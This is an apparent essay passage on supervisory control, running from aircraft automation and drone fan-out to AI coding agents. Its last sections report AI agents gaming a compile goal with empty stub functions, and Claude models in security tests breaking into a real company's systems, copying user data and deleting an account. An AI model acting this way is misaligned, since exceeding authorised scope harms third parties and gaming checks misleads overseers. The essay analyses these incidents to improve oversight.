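Sheridan's slides, *Human-Automation Interaction in Single Pilot Carrier Operation*, list three cases in which people shouldn't be in charge: when they are inattentive, when they have no time to respond, and when they don't know what to do. It is hard to tell when one of these applies. In *Automation as alien*, Sheridan (2014) suggests that automation could at least take control to "buy time" for the person, but asks how long it should wait before doing so.

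Sheridan and Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, compare warning the driver with having the computer act directly. In their example, the car ahead brakes suddenly and the driver doesn't respond. A warning prevents the accident only if the computer detects the danger and correctly judges that the driver isn't braking, and the driver then responds in time. If these chances are 95, 99 and 70 per cent, a warning succeeds 66 per cent of the time. Automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver's response, so it succeeds 94 per cent of the time.

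The computer is equally likely to intervene wrongly in either case, but the harm differs. A needless warning is annoying, while needless braking may cause the car behind to crash into this one. Inagaki and Sheridan calculate the probabilities and discuss these harms in words. Putting a number on the harms as well gives a simple rule. Let:

- p be the chance that the danger is real, given what the sensors show
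- q be the chance that the person would deal with a real danger in time
- A be the harm of the accident
- W be the average harm of a wrong intervention

If the computer waits, an accident happens only when the danger is real and the person fails to deal with it. If it acts, and correct interventions always work, harm comes only from acting on a false alarm. The computer should therefore act when:

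p × (1 − q) × A > (1 − p) × W

The table uses invented numbers and sets the harm of a crash, A, at 1,000.

| Case | p | q | W | Expected harm of waiting | Expected harm of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 at the last moment for recovery | 90% | 5% | 10 | 855 | 1 |
| MCAS with one vane, if pilots nearly always stop it | 10% | 99% | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| MCAS with one vane, if half of false activations cause a crash | 10% | 99% | 500 | 1 | 450 |
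| MCAS with two vanes that must agree | 99% | 99% | 500 | 9.9 | 5 |

Auto GCAS passes easily, partly because it acts late. As long as the computer can still save the aircraft a second later, waiting does almost no harm. Waiting also improves the evidence, because a pilot who hasn't pulled up by the last moment is probably in trouble.

The two one-vane rows differ only in W. Acting on one vane looks barely worthwhile if pilots can be relied on to stop a false activation, and is hundreds of times worse than doing nothing if they can't. The safety case therefore depended almost entirely on the reaction-time assumption. Adding a second vane makes false alarms rare, which changes the answer even if pilots are no better at stopping MCAS. For a weapon such as the Patriot, W is very large however well the crew is trained.

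Designers have to guess most of the numbers in this rule, so they should rely on it only when the margin is wide. A result of 1 against 0.9 is too close. In the slides, Sheridan says expected value is too liberal a criterion for deciding how much to prepare for surprises, and planning for the worst case is too conservative.

People also object to some interventions more than others. Inagaki and Sheridan describe driving-simulator experiments in which the computer never made a mistake. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but were reluctant to let the computer block a lane change, even though blocking prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a computer doing something they have failed to do, but dislike being stopped from doing what they want. This may partly explain why pilots have welcomed Auto GCAS while still arguing about hard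 limits. A soft limit is a reasonable compromise when the person may know something the computer doesn't and has time to override it.

### What is the pilot still responsible for?

Aviation rules give the captain final authority over the aircraft, and US rules also make the captain directly responsible for its operation. Holding the captain responsible is fair only if the captain can use that authority. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that it may be unwise to blame people just because they were formally in command, when they had too little time to act.

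A fairer test of responsibility is what the pilot knew, could control and had time to do. The Qantas captain can't be held responsible for the 1.8 seconds when his stick had no effect. He was responsible for what came next, including the decision to divert and the landing without an autopilot. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau judged the crew's response timely and appropriate. An F-16 pilot who overrides Auto GCAS takes back responsibility for avoiding the ground. A pilot who blacks out can't make that choice, but may still have to explain the flying that caused the blackout.

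The captain of the earlier Lion Air flight is a harder case. He couldn't have reported MCAS by name, but he knew that his stick shaker had run for about an hour and a half and that he had cut the power to the stabiliser motor. He didn't tell the engineers about either. Those omissions were his own responsibility, even though Boeing had created the danger. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, and that removing any one of them could have made the accident less likely or less severe.

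When authority moves to a machine, responsibility should move to the people who chose its limits, its sensors and the reaction time it allows, but it can be hard to hold any of them to account. In 2021, Boeing admitted in a settlement with US prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him. Sheridan points out that many people in an organisation share authority and responsibility, and that investigators may struggle to tell whether a failure came from design, installation, maintenance or use.

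Sheridan therefore proposes a policy that settles these questions in advance by specifying what people must do in particular situations, who is responsible for which failures and what evidence will count. Under such a policy, Boeing would have had to state in writing that MAX pilots were responsible for stopping a false MCAS activation within three seconds, which it could hardly have done without telling them that MCAS existed.

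## How many machines can one person command?

Boeing's three-second assumption proved too optimistic even for pilots who had only one aircraft to watch. Someone who supervises several machines may be busy with a different one when trouble starts. But military planners would like one person to operate several aircraft, whereas the Predator and the Shadow each needed two people to operate one.

### Five drones or three?

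Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can keep usefully at work. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich derive it from the neglect time, which is how long a machine works acceptably while the person ignores it, and the interaction time, which is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again.

Suppose a drone can search an area for 60 seconds before it needs a new order, and each order takes the operator 15 seconds. While the first drone works alone, the operator can attend to four others for 15 seconds each, and then return to the first just as it needs help:

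fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 60 / 15 + 1 = 5

Each drone needs 15 seconds of the operator's attention out of every 75, or 20 per cent. A car has a neglect time close to zero, so nobody can drive two at once. The formula applies to any machine that works alone between orders, including AI agents that a programmer runs at the same time.

A longer neglect time doesn't always help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that very detailed instructions could keep a robot running longer but might take more time to write than they save. A designer could also lengthen the neglect time just by slowing the robot down, because it would then take longer to reach the next obstacle.

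Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with simulated robots. Eight people raced to find ten targets in a maze, with 18 robots available to each person. When the robots stopped at every obstacle, people kept an average of 1.5 moving. They kept 2.9 moving when the robots could bounce off obstacles, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a way around nearby obstacles. In a maze with fewer obstacles, people kept 9.1 of the planning robots moving. Fan-out therefore depends on the task as well as the machine.

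The number of machines one person can command also depends on trust. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it got stuck, but this overestimated how long people would leave one alone in practice. Users redirected robots early when they saw them heading for dead ends, or gave them short, safe goals because they doubted that the robots could manage longer ones.

Olsen and Wood therefore switched to measuring how long a robot stays active between orders. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of an interface for commanding fleets of inspection drones, uses this version of the formula. Operators took about 51 seconds to replan a drone's route, about 38 to steer one by hand after a problem such as a lost GPS signal, and only 5 to launch a recharged drone. Weighted by how often each task was expected, these times give a fan-out of ten to eleven drones.

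### The cost of waiting

The basic formula works only if the drones need help one at a time and the operator always responds at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a drone spends waiting. If each drone waits 10 seconds on average before the operator attends to it, then:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 = 60 / (15 + 10) + 1 = 3.4

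The operator can now handle only three drones properly instead of five. A drone may wait because the operator is helping another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. The formula counts both delays as if they used up the operator's time, which isn't strictly true of the first, because the operator is working on another drone. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not a prediction.

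Queues can form even when the operator is idle most of the time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robot learning, estimated from tests of single robots that ten robots would keep one operator busy 8.5 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on the task. It also warned that these averages don't limit how many robots may raise an alert at once. At the 31 per cent load, each robot needs help about 3 per cent of the time. If the requests are independent, two or more robots will need help at once about 4 per cent of the time.

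Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting in an experiment with 12 people, each of whom supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves, and the participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Three people used each of four versions of a scheduling aid. In the most automated version, at level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed this within 30 seconds.

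In the busier of two sessions, counting the waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 per cent for the most automated version and by up to 67 per cent for the others.

Drones waited mostly because participants hadn't noticed that they needed help. This accounted for 63 per cent of the waiting time in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one, while queues accounted for little. Cummings and Mitchell counted waiting time as unnoticed only when the participant was doing nothing else, which suggests that a better alert would have helped more than faster controls. But the experiment recorded activity through the computer, so a participant thinking hard about another drone could have looked idle.

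One version of the aid was meant to prevent overload by highlighting busy periods ahead and suggesting changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these users were not effectively controlling even their four drones. Three people are too few to rank the aids reliably, but the result fits the complacency experiments of 1993.

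### The most and the best

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared simulator studies of people supervising several vehicles. In every study, a computer kept the vehicles stable. The table shows five of the results.

| Vehicles | Who navigated | Who chose the next step of the mission | Most that one person handled |
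|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones, basic version | Person | Person | 1 |
| Small drones with an autopilot | Computer, with the person's approval | Person | 2 |
| Combat drones | Computer, with the person's approval | Person, from the computer's suggestions | 5 |
| Munitions that search for targets | Computer alone | Computer, with the person's approval or a chance to veto | 8 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Computer alone | Computer, with the person's approval | 12 |

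The fan-out formula predicts this trend, because a vehicle that navigates by itself needs attention less often. But the vehicles also had different jobs. A missile on a one-way flight needs few orders after launch, so we can't infer much from the twelve Tomahawks about how many fighters a person could command.

In most of these studies, experts judged only whether the operator's performance was acceptable. Cummings and her colleagues also describe a model that penalized fuel use, missed targets and delays. It predicted the best results with two to four combat drones per operator, and significantly worse results beyond about five. A person may therefore get more done with fewer machines than the maximum they can handle.

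An operator with more machines also has more proposals to approve. In one of the studies, operators of combat drones got used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and with more automation they destroyed more objects that weren't targets.

### Calling a play

An operator can save time by giving larger orders. An American football team practises its plays in advance, so the quarterback can start a complicated eleven-person manoeuvre by calling its name. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, propose that people delegate to machines in a similar way. The person and the machine share a hierarchy of tasks, and the person can give an order at any level, from a whole mission to a single movement.

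A play is a named manoeuvre with adjustable details. One play could be to patrol a box on a map. If the pilot gave only its name, the play would use default values for the height, the fuel reserve and the distance to keep from a border. A pilot who had more time, or knew of a danger near the border, could change one of these and keep the other defaults. The defaults still matter, but the pilot can see them and knows which ones can change.

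Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007) designed a control station along these lines for military robots, which they describe in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*. The operator picks a template such as reconnaissance or surveillance and chooses some of its settings. Either the operator or the computer can fill in the rest.

In IMPACT, a later US military research project, the computer also chose the vehicle. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (2022) gives the example of an operator who calls a play to watch a building from the air. One program recommends a drone based on its travel time and fuel use, and another works out the route. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) reports that one person could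 effectively manage a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base this way.

NASA researchers compared three ways for one operator to attack a target with two drones, one to mark the target with a laser and the other to fire:

- **Separate tools:** arm the laser, point it at the target, send the coordinates to the armed drone, switch to that drone, arm the missile and fire.
- **Scripts:** select a script that handles the laser, switch drones, arm the weapons and fire.
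- **A play:** select "Prosecute Target" and fire.

People who used plays reacted faster, did better on a second task and reported less workload. The play shortened the interaction time in the fan-out calculation. But it also removed four steps at which an operator might have noticed a wrong target, and speed and workload scores don't measure that loss.

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested plays in a simulated game of capture the flag, in which people commanded a team of robots against an equal number of opponents. Plays helped people win more often and faster when they couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. People did best when they could also steer individual robots by hand, although this slightly increased their workload. In the third experiment, flexible interfaces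 improved performance with four robots but not with eight, possibly because people with eight robots no longer had time to choose how to command them.

Plays save the most time in situations their designers foresaw. If a surveillance play has a drone circle a building but smoke covers one side, the operator has to accept a poor view, adjust the play or guide the drone by hand. Guiding it by hand takes longer, so the operator's fan-out falls just when the situation becomes difficult. Manual guidance also requires a skill the operator may rarely practise.

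### One commander and a hundred robots

At Fort Campbell in November 2021, one commander directed a swarm of about 100 small ground robots and drones through a mock town. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) firmly concludes that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

The basic formula would make it look nearly impossible for one person to command 100 robots. If the commander spent 15 seconds giving each robot separate orders, each would have to work alone for about 25 minutes while the commander dealt with the other 99. But the commander mostly gave orders to groups. With six groups, each would have to work alone for only 75 seconds.

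The team prepared the mission plan beforehand, and the commander started its phases and added orders through a virtual-reality headset. When the commander ordered a survey of a building, for example, software chose suitable robots nearby, which planned their own routes. Drones with low batteries could swap places with fresh ones without the commander's help.

Adams and colleagues continually estimated the commander's workload from measurements such as speech and physical effort. Only 3.2 per cent of some 12,000 estimates showed overload, but these could come one after another. According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, the longest overload in one part of a mission lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds.

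The results come from only two commanders, both members of the team that built the system. The robots identified enemies and bombs by reading printed tags, which is much easier than recognising real ones. The robots cost between about 750 and 3,900 dollars each, so a commander could accept losing a few. The exercise shows that one person can direct a hundred machines as a group, but it does not show whether one person could look after that many if the loss of any one were serious.

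### Drones that follow a fighter

Penney (2022), in *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations*, recalls that designers gave the F-4 a second cockpit because they feared that one person couldn't fly the aircraft, run the radar and fire the missiles. Better displays and computers later allowed one pilot to do all three in the F-15. The US Air Force now plans to have fighter pilots command additional aircraft as well.

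Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed fighters that will carry out orders from pilots of crewed ones. The U.S. Air Force briefing *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* contrasts the "Direct Aircraft Control" of today's drones with "Intent-based Commands and Monitoring". With an intent-based command, a fighter pilot can order a patrol, for example, and leave the headings to the drone's software. The pilot also won't have to manage the whole flight, because maintenance crews will launch the drones, and air traffic controllers or the drones' own software will handle them near the airfield.

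On 21 October 2025, the pilot of an F-22 used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, an existing drone that stood in for a CCA, over a test range in Nevada. According to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025), the flight was one of a series that the drone's maker, General Atomics, had backed with its own money while competing for the CCA contract.

An F-22 pilot first directed an actual CCA in early October 2026. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the pilot sent high-level tactical orders to a single Anduril YFQ-44A. The drone's software turned these orders into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Crewed fighters had flown beside CCAs that summer but had not controlled them.

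NAVAIR's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics* describes pilots in a simulator who used a touch-screen tablet to direct "multiple CCA" at once against complex threats. It doesn't give the number of drones or compare the pilots' results with those of pilots who had fewer drones or none. The public evidence therefore shows that a fighter pilot can direct one drone in flight, but not how many more would be useful.

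Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, notes that proposed ratios range from three to eight drones per crewed fighter, and that it is unclear how many the Air Force now expects. The service has already ordered two designs into production and wants at least 500 drones by 2032.

Unlike the operators in most of the simulator studies, fighter pilots also have to fly and defend their own aircraft. Suppose a pilot can give 40 per cent of their attention to the drones, and each order takes 15 seconds.

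| Drones | Share of the pilot's attention for each | Time each must work alone between orders |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 98 seconds |
| 8 | 5% | 285 seconds |

At 250 metres per second, a drone covers about 70 kilometres in 285 seconds. A pilot with eight drones would therefore need plays that command several at once, or software the pilot can trust with much of the fight. The 40 per cent figure is a guess, and it could fall to zero when someone fires a missile at the pilot.

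Jamming makes matters worse, because the drone must work alone for as long as the enemy blocks the link. *GURU* (2026) describes a DARPA programme in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS. Drones that can work without either are safer to leave unattended, but the commander can't correct a bad order during the jamming.

On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, warned that "we risk drowning people in the data" once everything is connected. He wants computers to reduce a complex battle to fairly simple, intuitive decisions. He compared the ideal to a phone, which is complex inside but easy to use.

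Sensor fusion already does part of this job, but a simple symbol can hide how weak the evidence behind it is, as happened with the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. With eight drones, a pilot would have more such symbols to judge and less time for each. The lower end of the proposed range is easier to defend, since Cummings's model favoured two to four drones even for operators who weren't also flying an aircraft.

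The programme has also had a flight mishap. The Air Force's briefing lists "Continued despite mishap!" among the things it has learned but gives no cause, so outsiders can't tell whether the mishap is relevant to supervision. A misunderstood order would be much more relevant than a broken engine.

### When robotaxis ask for help

Robotaxi companies already supervise large fleets on public roads. When a car's software can't determine how to proceed, such as at a blocked lane, it sends a question to a remote assistant, who looks through the car's cameras and answers or suggests a path. The software controls the steering and brakes throughout, so a slow answer usually causes a delay rather than a crash.

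Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, told CNBC in 2023 that its cars got remote help for 2 to 4 per cent of their driving time. It had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and said assistants answered more than 98 per cent of requests within three seconds. These figures imply that the average assistant was busy 30 to 80 per cent of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time.

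Waymo has since reported a much higher ratio. In February 2026, it told a US senator that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. If all the cars were driving, the average car would have to need help less than 1.6 per cent of the time to keep the assistants busy less than 70 per cent of the time. Neither company's ratio includes everyone who keeps the cars running, such as the crews who collect stranded ones.

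Robotaxi companies can reach such ratios partly because their assistants share the work. Suppose one assistant looks after 20 cars that each need help 3 per cent of the time. The assistant is busy 60 per cent of the time, so a car that needs help has to wait roughly six times in ten. If ten assistants share 200 such cars, each assistant is as busy as before, but a standard queueing formula gives a car only about a 10 per cent chance of having to wait.

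Sharing assistants works only while the cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent an assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that the surge in requests created a backlog. Some cars stood still and added to the traffic jams. In the example with ten assistants, if all 200 cars send a request at once and each takes 30 seconds to answer, the last car waits nearly ten minutes.

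Waymo responded mainly by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, which increased the neglect time in the formula. Hiring enough assistants for the worst hour of the year would have left most of them idle the rest of the time. Another approach is to help assistants choose which car to deal with first. *FleetAgent* (2026) proposes software that predicts which vehicles are likely to need attention and briefly explains their situation.

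More remote assistants wouldn't have helped when Cruise's cars lost contact in August 2023. About ten of them stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked traffic. The company blamed crowds at a music festival for overloading the mobile network.

Fighter pilots are likely to face both problems at once. An enemy attack would affect several drones together, and jamming could cut them all off. There is also only one pilot, rather than a pool of 70. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want to be able to pass control of drones to one another, which would let pilots share some of the work, but the other pilots nearby would probably be under attack too.

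A robotaxi can often stop and wait for an answer, but a jet can't. A jet's software needs a safe default for when nobody replies, such as flying home along a set route. That default has to be chosen carefully, as two of the Army's Gray Eagles ran out of fuel while circling. Someone has to decide before take-off how long each drone may wait for its pilot and what it should do if no reply comes.

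## Can AI agents be given goals as aircraft are given flight paths?

A drone that has lost its link can only follow the orders it already has. An AI agent may work alone for hours, so its users similarly rely on the orders they gave it. Animats extended the fighter pilot's argument to programming, a comparison that depends on an agent carrying out an order about as faithfully as an autopilot does.

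### A heading and a bug

Suppose a pilot sets an autopilot to a heading of 180 degrees, and a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a fault in an online shop. Because of the fault, customers who enter an expired discount code get an error message and can't pay.

The heading leaves the autopilot almost nothing to decide, because engineers chose the rule that turns a heading error into a bank angle long before the flight. The programmer's order, however, requires the agent to make a business decision about how the shop handles an expired discount code. The shop could ignore the code and charge the full price, ask the customer to remove it, or honour the discount anyway. All three let the customer pay, but the owner may hate the third.

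| | Autopilot told to fly a heading of 180 | Agent told to fix the checkout |
|---|---|---|
| What the order leaves open | Almost nothing | What to do with expired codes, and which parts of the program to change |
| How people measure success | The compass gives the error in degrees at every moment | Tests give a pass or a fail, for the cases somebody thought of |
| What people know in advance | Engineers can calculate the bank angle for any error | The same request can produce different code each time |
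| Whether people can undo a mistake | The pilot can turn back, but can't undo a collision | The programmer can restore the old code, but can't unsend an email to customers |

The agent has an advantage in the last row as long as it works on a copy of the program, because its changes can be discarded, while a pilot cannot return an aircraft to an earlier state. The agent's freedom to interpret instructions can also help. A good agent might have recognised the Global Hawk's planned taxi speed of 155 knots as a mistake.

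The agent's main disadvantage is that its progress is harder to measure. An autopilot that is 10 degrees off is closer to its target than one that is 20 degrees off, so the error always shows which way to correct. But a half-repaired program may not run at all, even if the repair is going well.

### A million lines in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the most impressive case so far of a programmer leaving the typing to agents, as Animats expected. Bun, which Jarred Sumner created, is a set of tools for running and testing JavaScript programs. It consisted of about 535,000 lines of Zig, a programming language in which programmers must specify when to free memory. Mistakes in doing so had caused leaks and crashes. Rust, another language, catches many such mistakes before the program runs.

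Sumner estimated that three engineers would need a year to translate Bun into Rust by hand. Instead, he directed up to 64 copies of the AI model Claude at a time and adopted the result after 11 days. The work cost about 165,000 dollars at list prices. Finishing quickly left colleagues less time to add features to the old program that the new one would then need too. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, such additions can stretch a rewrite planned for nine months to more than two years.

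Sumner specified a great deal before the agents wrote any code. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then compiled a table of how long the program should keep each piece of data in memory. Sumner read both. He also ruled out improvements to the design for the time being, so the agents had little to decide beyond how to translate each file faithfully.

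He first tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files. One agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. When the agents had translated all the files this way, none of the code worked. The compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, reported about 16,000 errors, and these became the agents' next tasks.

After that, the tests measured progress. Bun's developers had written them in a third language, so the same tests could run on both the old program and the new one. The tests included more than a million checks. Within two days of the first full run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner adopted the new version once every test passed on all six types of computer. He also checked that the tests were running, since an agent could have hidden failures by skipping tests.

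This was supervisory control in Sheridan and Hennessy's strict sense. The agents ran the tests, compared the results with the intended ones and corrected the differences. Sumner watched their output, and when he saw a recurring mistake he changed their instructions instead of fixing the code himself.

The tests could guide the agents only on the behavior they covered. After the rewrite, users and developers found 19 things that it had broken, all of which the team has fixed. In one case, an agent had left a placeholder number in place of the real one. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version.

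Sumner has an interest in making this story sound good, because he works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. The year of work he says he avoided is his own estimate. But the new version runs in widely used products, including Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, so there is little doubt that the rewrite succeeded.

It is less clear how many other projects could succeed the same way. The old program defined the correct behaviour in almost every case, and a large set of existing tests could check it. A programmer who wants a new feature has neither. The project also took unusual skill. Willison (2026), who writes a widely read blog on AI and programming, called it "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". Sumner stopped typing most of the code, as Animats predicted, but he spent much of the time saved writing better orders and watching how the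 agents carried them out.

### Meeting the letter of an order

One of Sumner's orders was to get every part of the program to compile. Some agents did this by replacing functions that contained errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled but did nothing.

The agents also began writing long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any code that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. He caught it early because he was reading the output. Even if he hadn't, the tests would probably have exposed many of the empty functions later.

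The shop's agent could do the same thing by deleting the test that detects the checkout fault. A programmer can forbid that, but can't list every other way to meet the wording of a goal without achieving its purpose. With a heading, following the instruction and achieving its purpose are almost the same.

### The wrong company

An order can also rest on a false premise. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

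One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, was told to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application, but not which systems it could attack. After about 1,800 actions without success, it looked for anything else belonging to the company and found the website of a real company with almost the same name. It broke in, copied users' data and deleted an account, stopping only when the site no longer responded. This was the most aggressive of four runs that attacked the real company.

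In its written reasoning, Opus 4.7 described the website and its users as real. But it assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the site from the exercise network. It almost never considered whether anyone had given it permission.

Anthropic later replayed the run up to various points and questioned the model. Opus 4.7 maintained that it had authorisation in 75 per cent of its answers. When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that it did not cover them.

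The researchers also replayed the moment when the model found the website, with small changes to what it saw.

| What the researchers added | Replays in which the model still acted on the real site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of them only reading |
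| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made no difference, because the model already accepted this and needed a limit instead. Anthropic had already concluded in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) that clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet altogether.

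The July report put most of the blame on the faulty setup. By September, Anthropic had decided that the models' conduct was also at fault, because they interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and pursued the task even when this could do harm. The later judgement is more convincing. The Global Hawk's speed control had no information that could have revealed the error in its plan, but Opus 4.7 had written down the fact that should have made it stop. A human security tester who came across a real company's customer records would have been expected to call someone.

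Another incident suggests that writing the limit into the order may not be enough. Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package on a public site while describing its surroundings as simulated. In replays, the researchers inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped at once in 90 per cent of cases. When the model had taken three more steps after the reminder, it stopped in only 40 per cent. An autopilot follows its set heading as closely after an hour as it did at the start, but an agent's instructions can lose their influence as its own recent work piles up. A limit that matters should therefore be enforced outside the model, for example by a network that can't reach the internet.

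These incidents involved only seven runs, and Anthropic found no others as serious when it searched hundreds of millions of records. The models had orders to attack something and ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, and the company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But in a simulated version of the situation, where the only solution lay outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time, which is still far too often for an unsupervised agent.

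### How literally should an agent take its orders?

OpenAI's Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026, sets out how the company wants its AI models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to people's intentions and open to their oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

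Literal obedience fails in cases the user didn't foresee, but an agent that guesses what the user "really" wants may substitute its own judgement for the user's. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage that takes a middle course. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that the user may regret it, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision. An agent repairing the checkout could likewise warn the owner that honouring expired codes will lose money, and leave the choice to them.

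Under the revised Spec, models should also treat the side effects of their actions as real unless they are explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. This is a sensible response to the summer's incidents, including one where OpenAI's own models escaped a test and entered another company's systems. Mowshowitz asks why the rule covers only side effects. The Opus 4.7 case supports his objection, because the model mistook the real company for its target, so the damage was arguably a direct effect of its actions. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and help little with difficult cases.

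The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but they don't always behave that way. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, quotes the company's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Developers can also have agents present a plan before acting. Claude Code, for example, has a mode in which the agent can read files but can't change them until the user approves its plan. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, applied once to a whole task. It lets the user catch a misunderstanding while it is still easy to correct, and Sumner's written guide and three-file trial did the same on a larger scale. But a plan covers only what the agent expects to find. Opus 4.7 came across the real company after 1,800 actions, so a plan approved at the start would not have included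 it.

For discoveries like that, the agent has to stop and ask. An earlier edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), already advised models to work out which actions depend on guesses about the user's intent, and to ask about them where appropriate. Each question costs the user time and lowers the number of agents one person can supervise, so agents shouldn't ask about everything. A simple rule is to ask when:

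chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of the question

Suppose answering a question from the agent takes the user two minutes. If the agent has a 20 per cent chance of picking a name the user dislikes, and changing it takes one minute, guessing adds 0.2 minutes of work on average, so the agent should carry on without asking. If it has a 5 per cent chance of deleting records the owner needs, and restoring them takes 100 hours, guessing adds five hours on average, so it should ask.

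The second case shows why agents sometimes need to ask even when they feel confident. In one of Anthropic's replays, Opus 4.7 put the probability that it had authorisation at 95 per cent. Even if that figure had been right, a one-in-twenty chance of attacking an innocent company was ample reason to ask. An agent should therefore weigh the stakes as well as its confidence, and the person giving the order can help by naming the actions that always need permission.

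### Commander's intent

Armies have long had to give orders that still work when the plan fails and nobody can reach headquarters. Orders in the US military and allied forces include a "commander's intent", a short statement of the operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants at the end.

Suppose a lieutenant has orders to hold a bridge until noon, and the purpose is to protect a convoy on the road behind the river. The enemy then starts to cross at a shallow point upstream. A lieutenant who knows the purpose can move troops upstream, but one who knows only the order will obey it and stay at the bridge while the enemy reaches the convoy.

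A programmer could give the shop's agent an order in the same form: "Customers with expired codes should be able to pay the full price, because we are losing sales. Don't honour old discounts, and don't touch the payment records." This rules out both the unwanted discount and the deleted test, even though it doesn't mention the test. The Air Force's "intent-based commands" for drones are meant to work similarly, but an order to patrol an area conveys the pilot's intent only if it includes the purpose of the patrol.

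A stated purpose also gives the agent more freedom, so the purpose should come with limits. The lieutenant's knowledge of the convoy, for example, would not justify shelling a village. An agent told only how important its goal is may find reasons to go further than anyone wanted.

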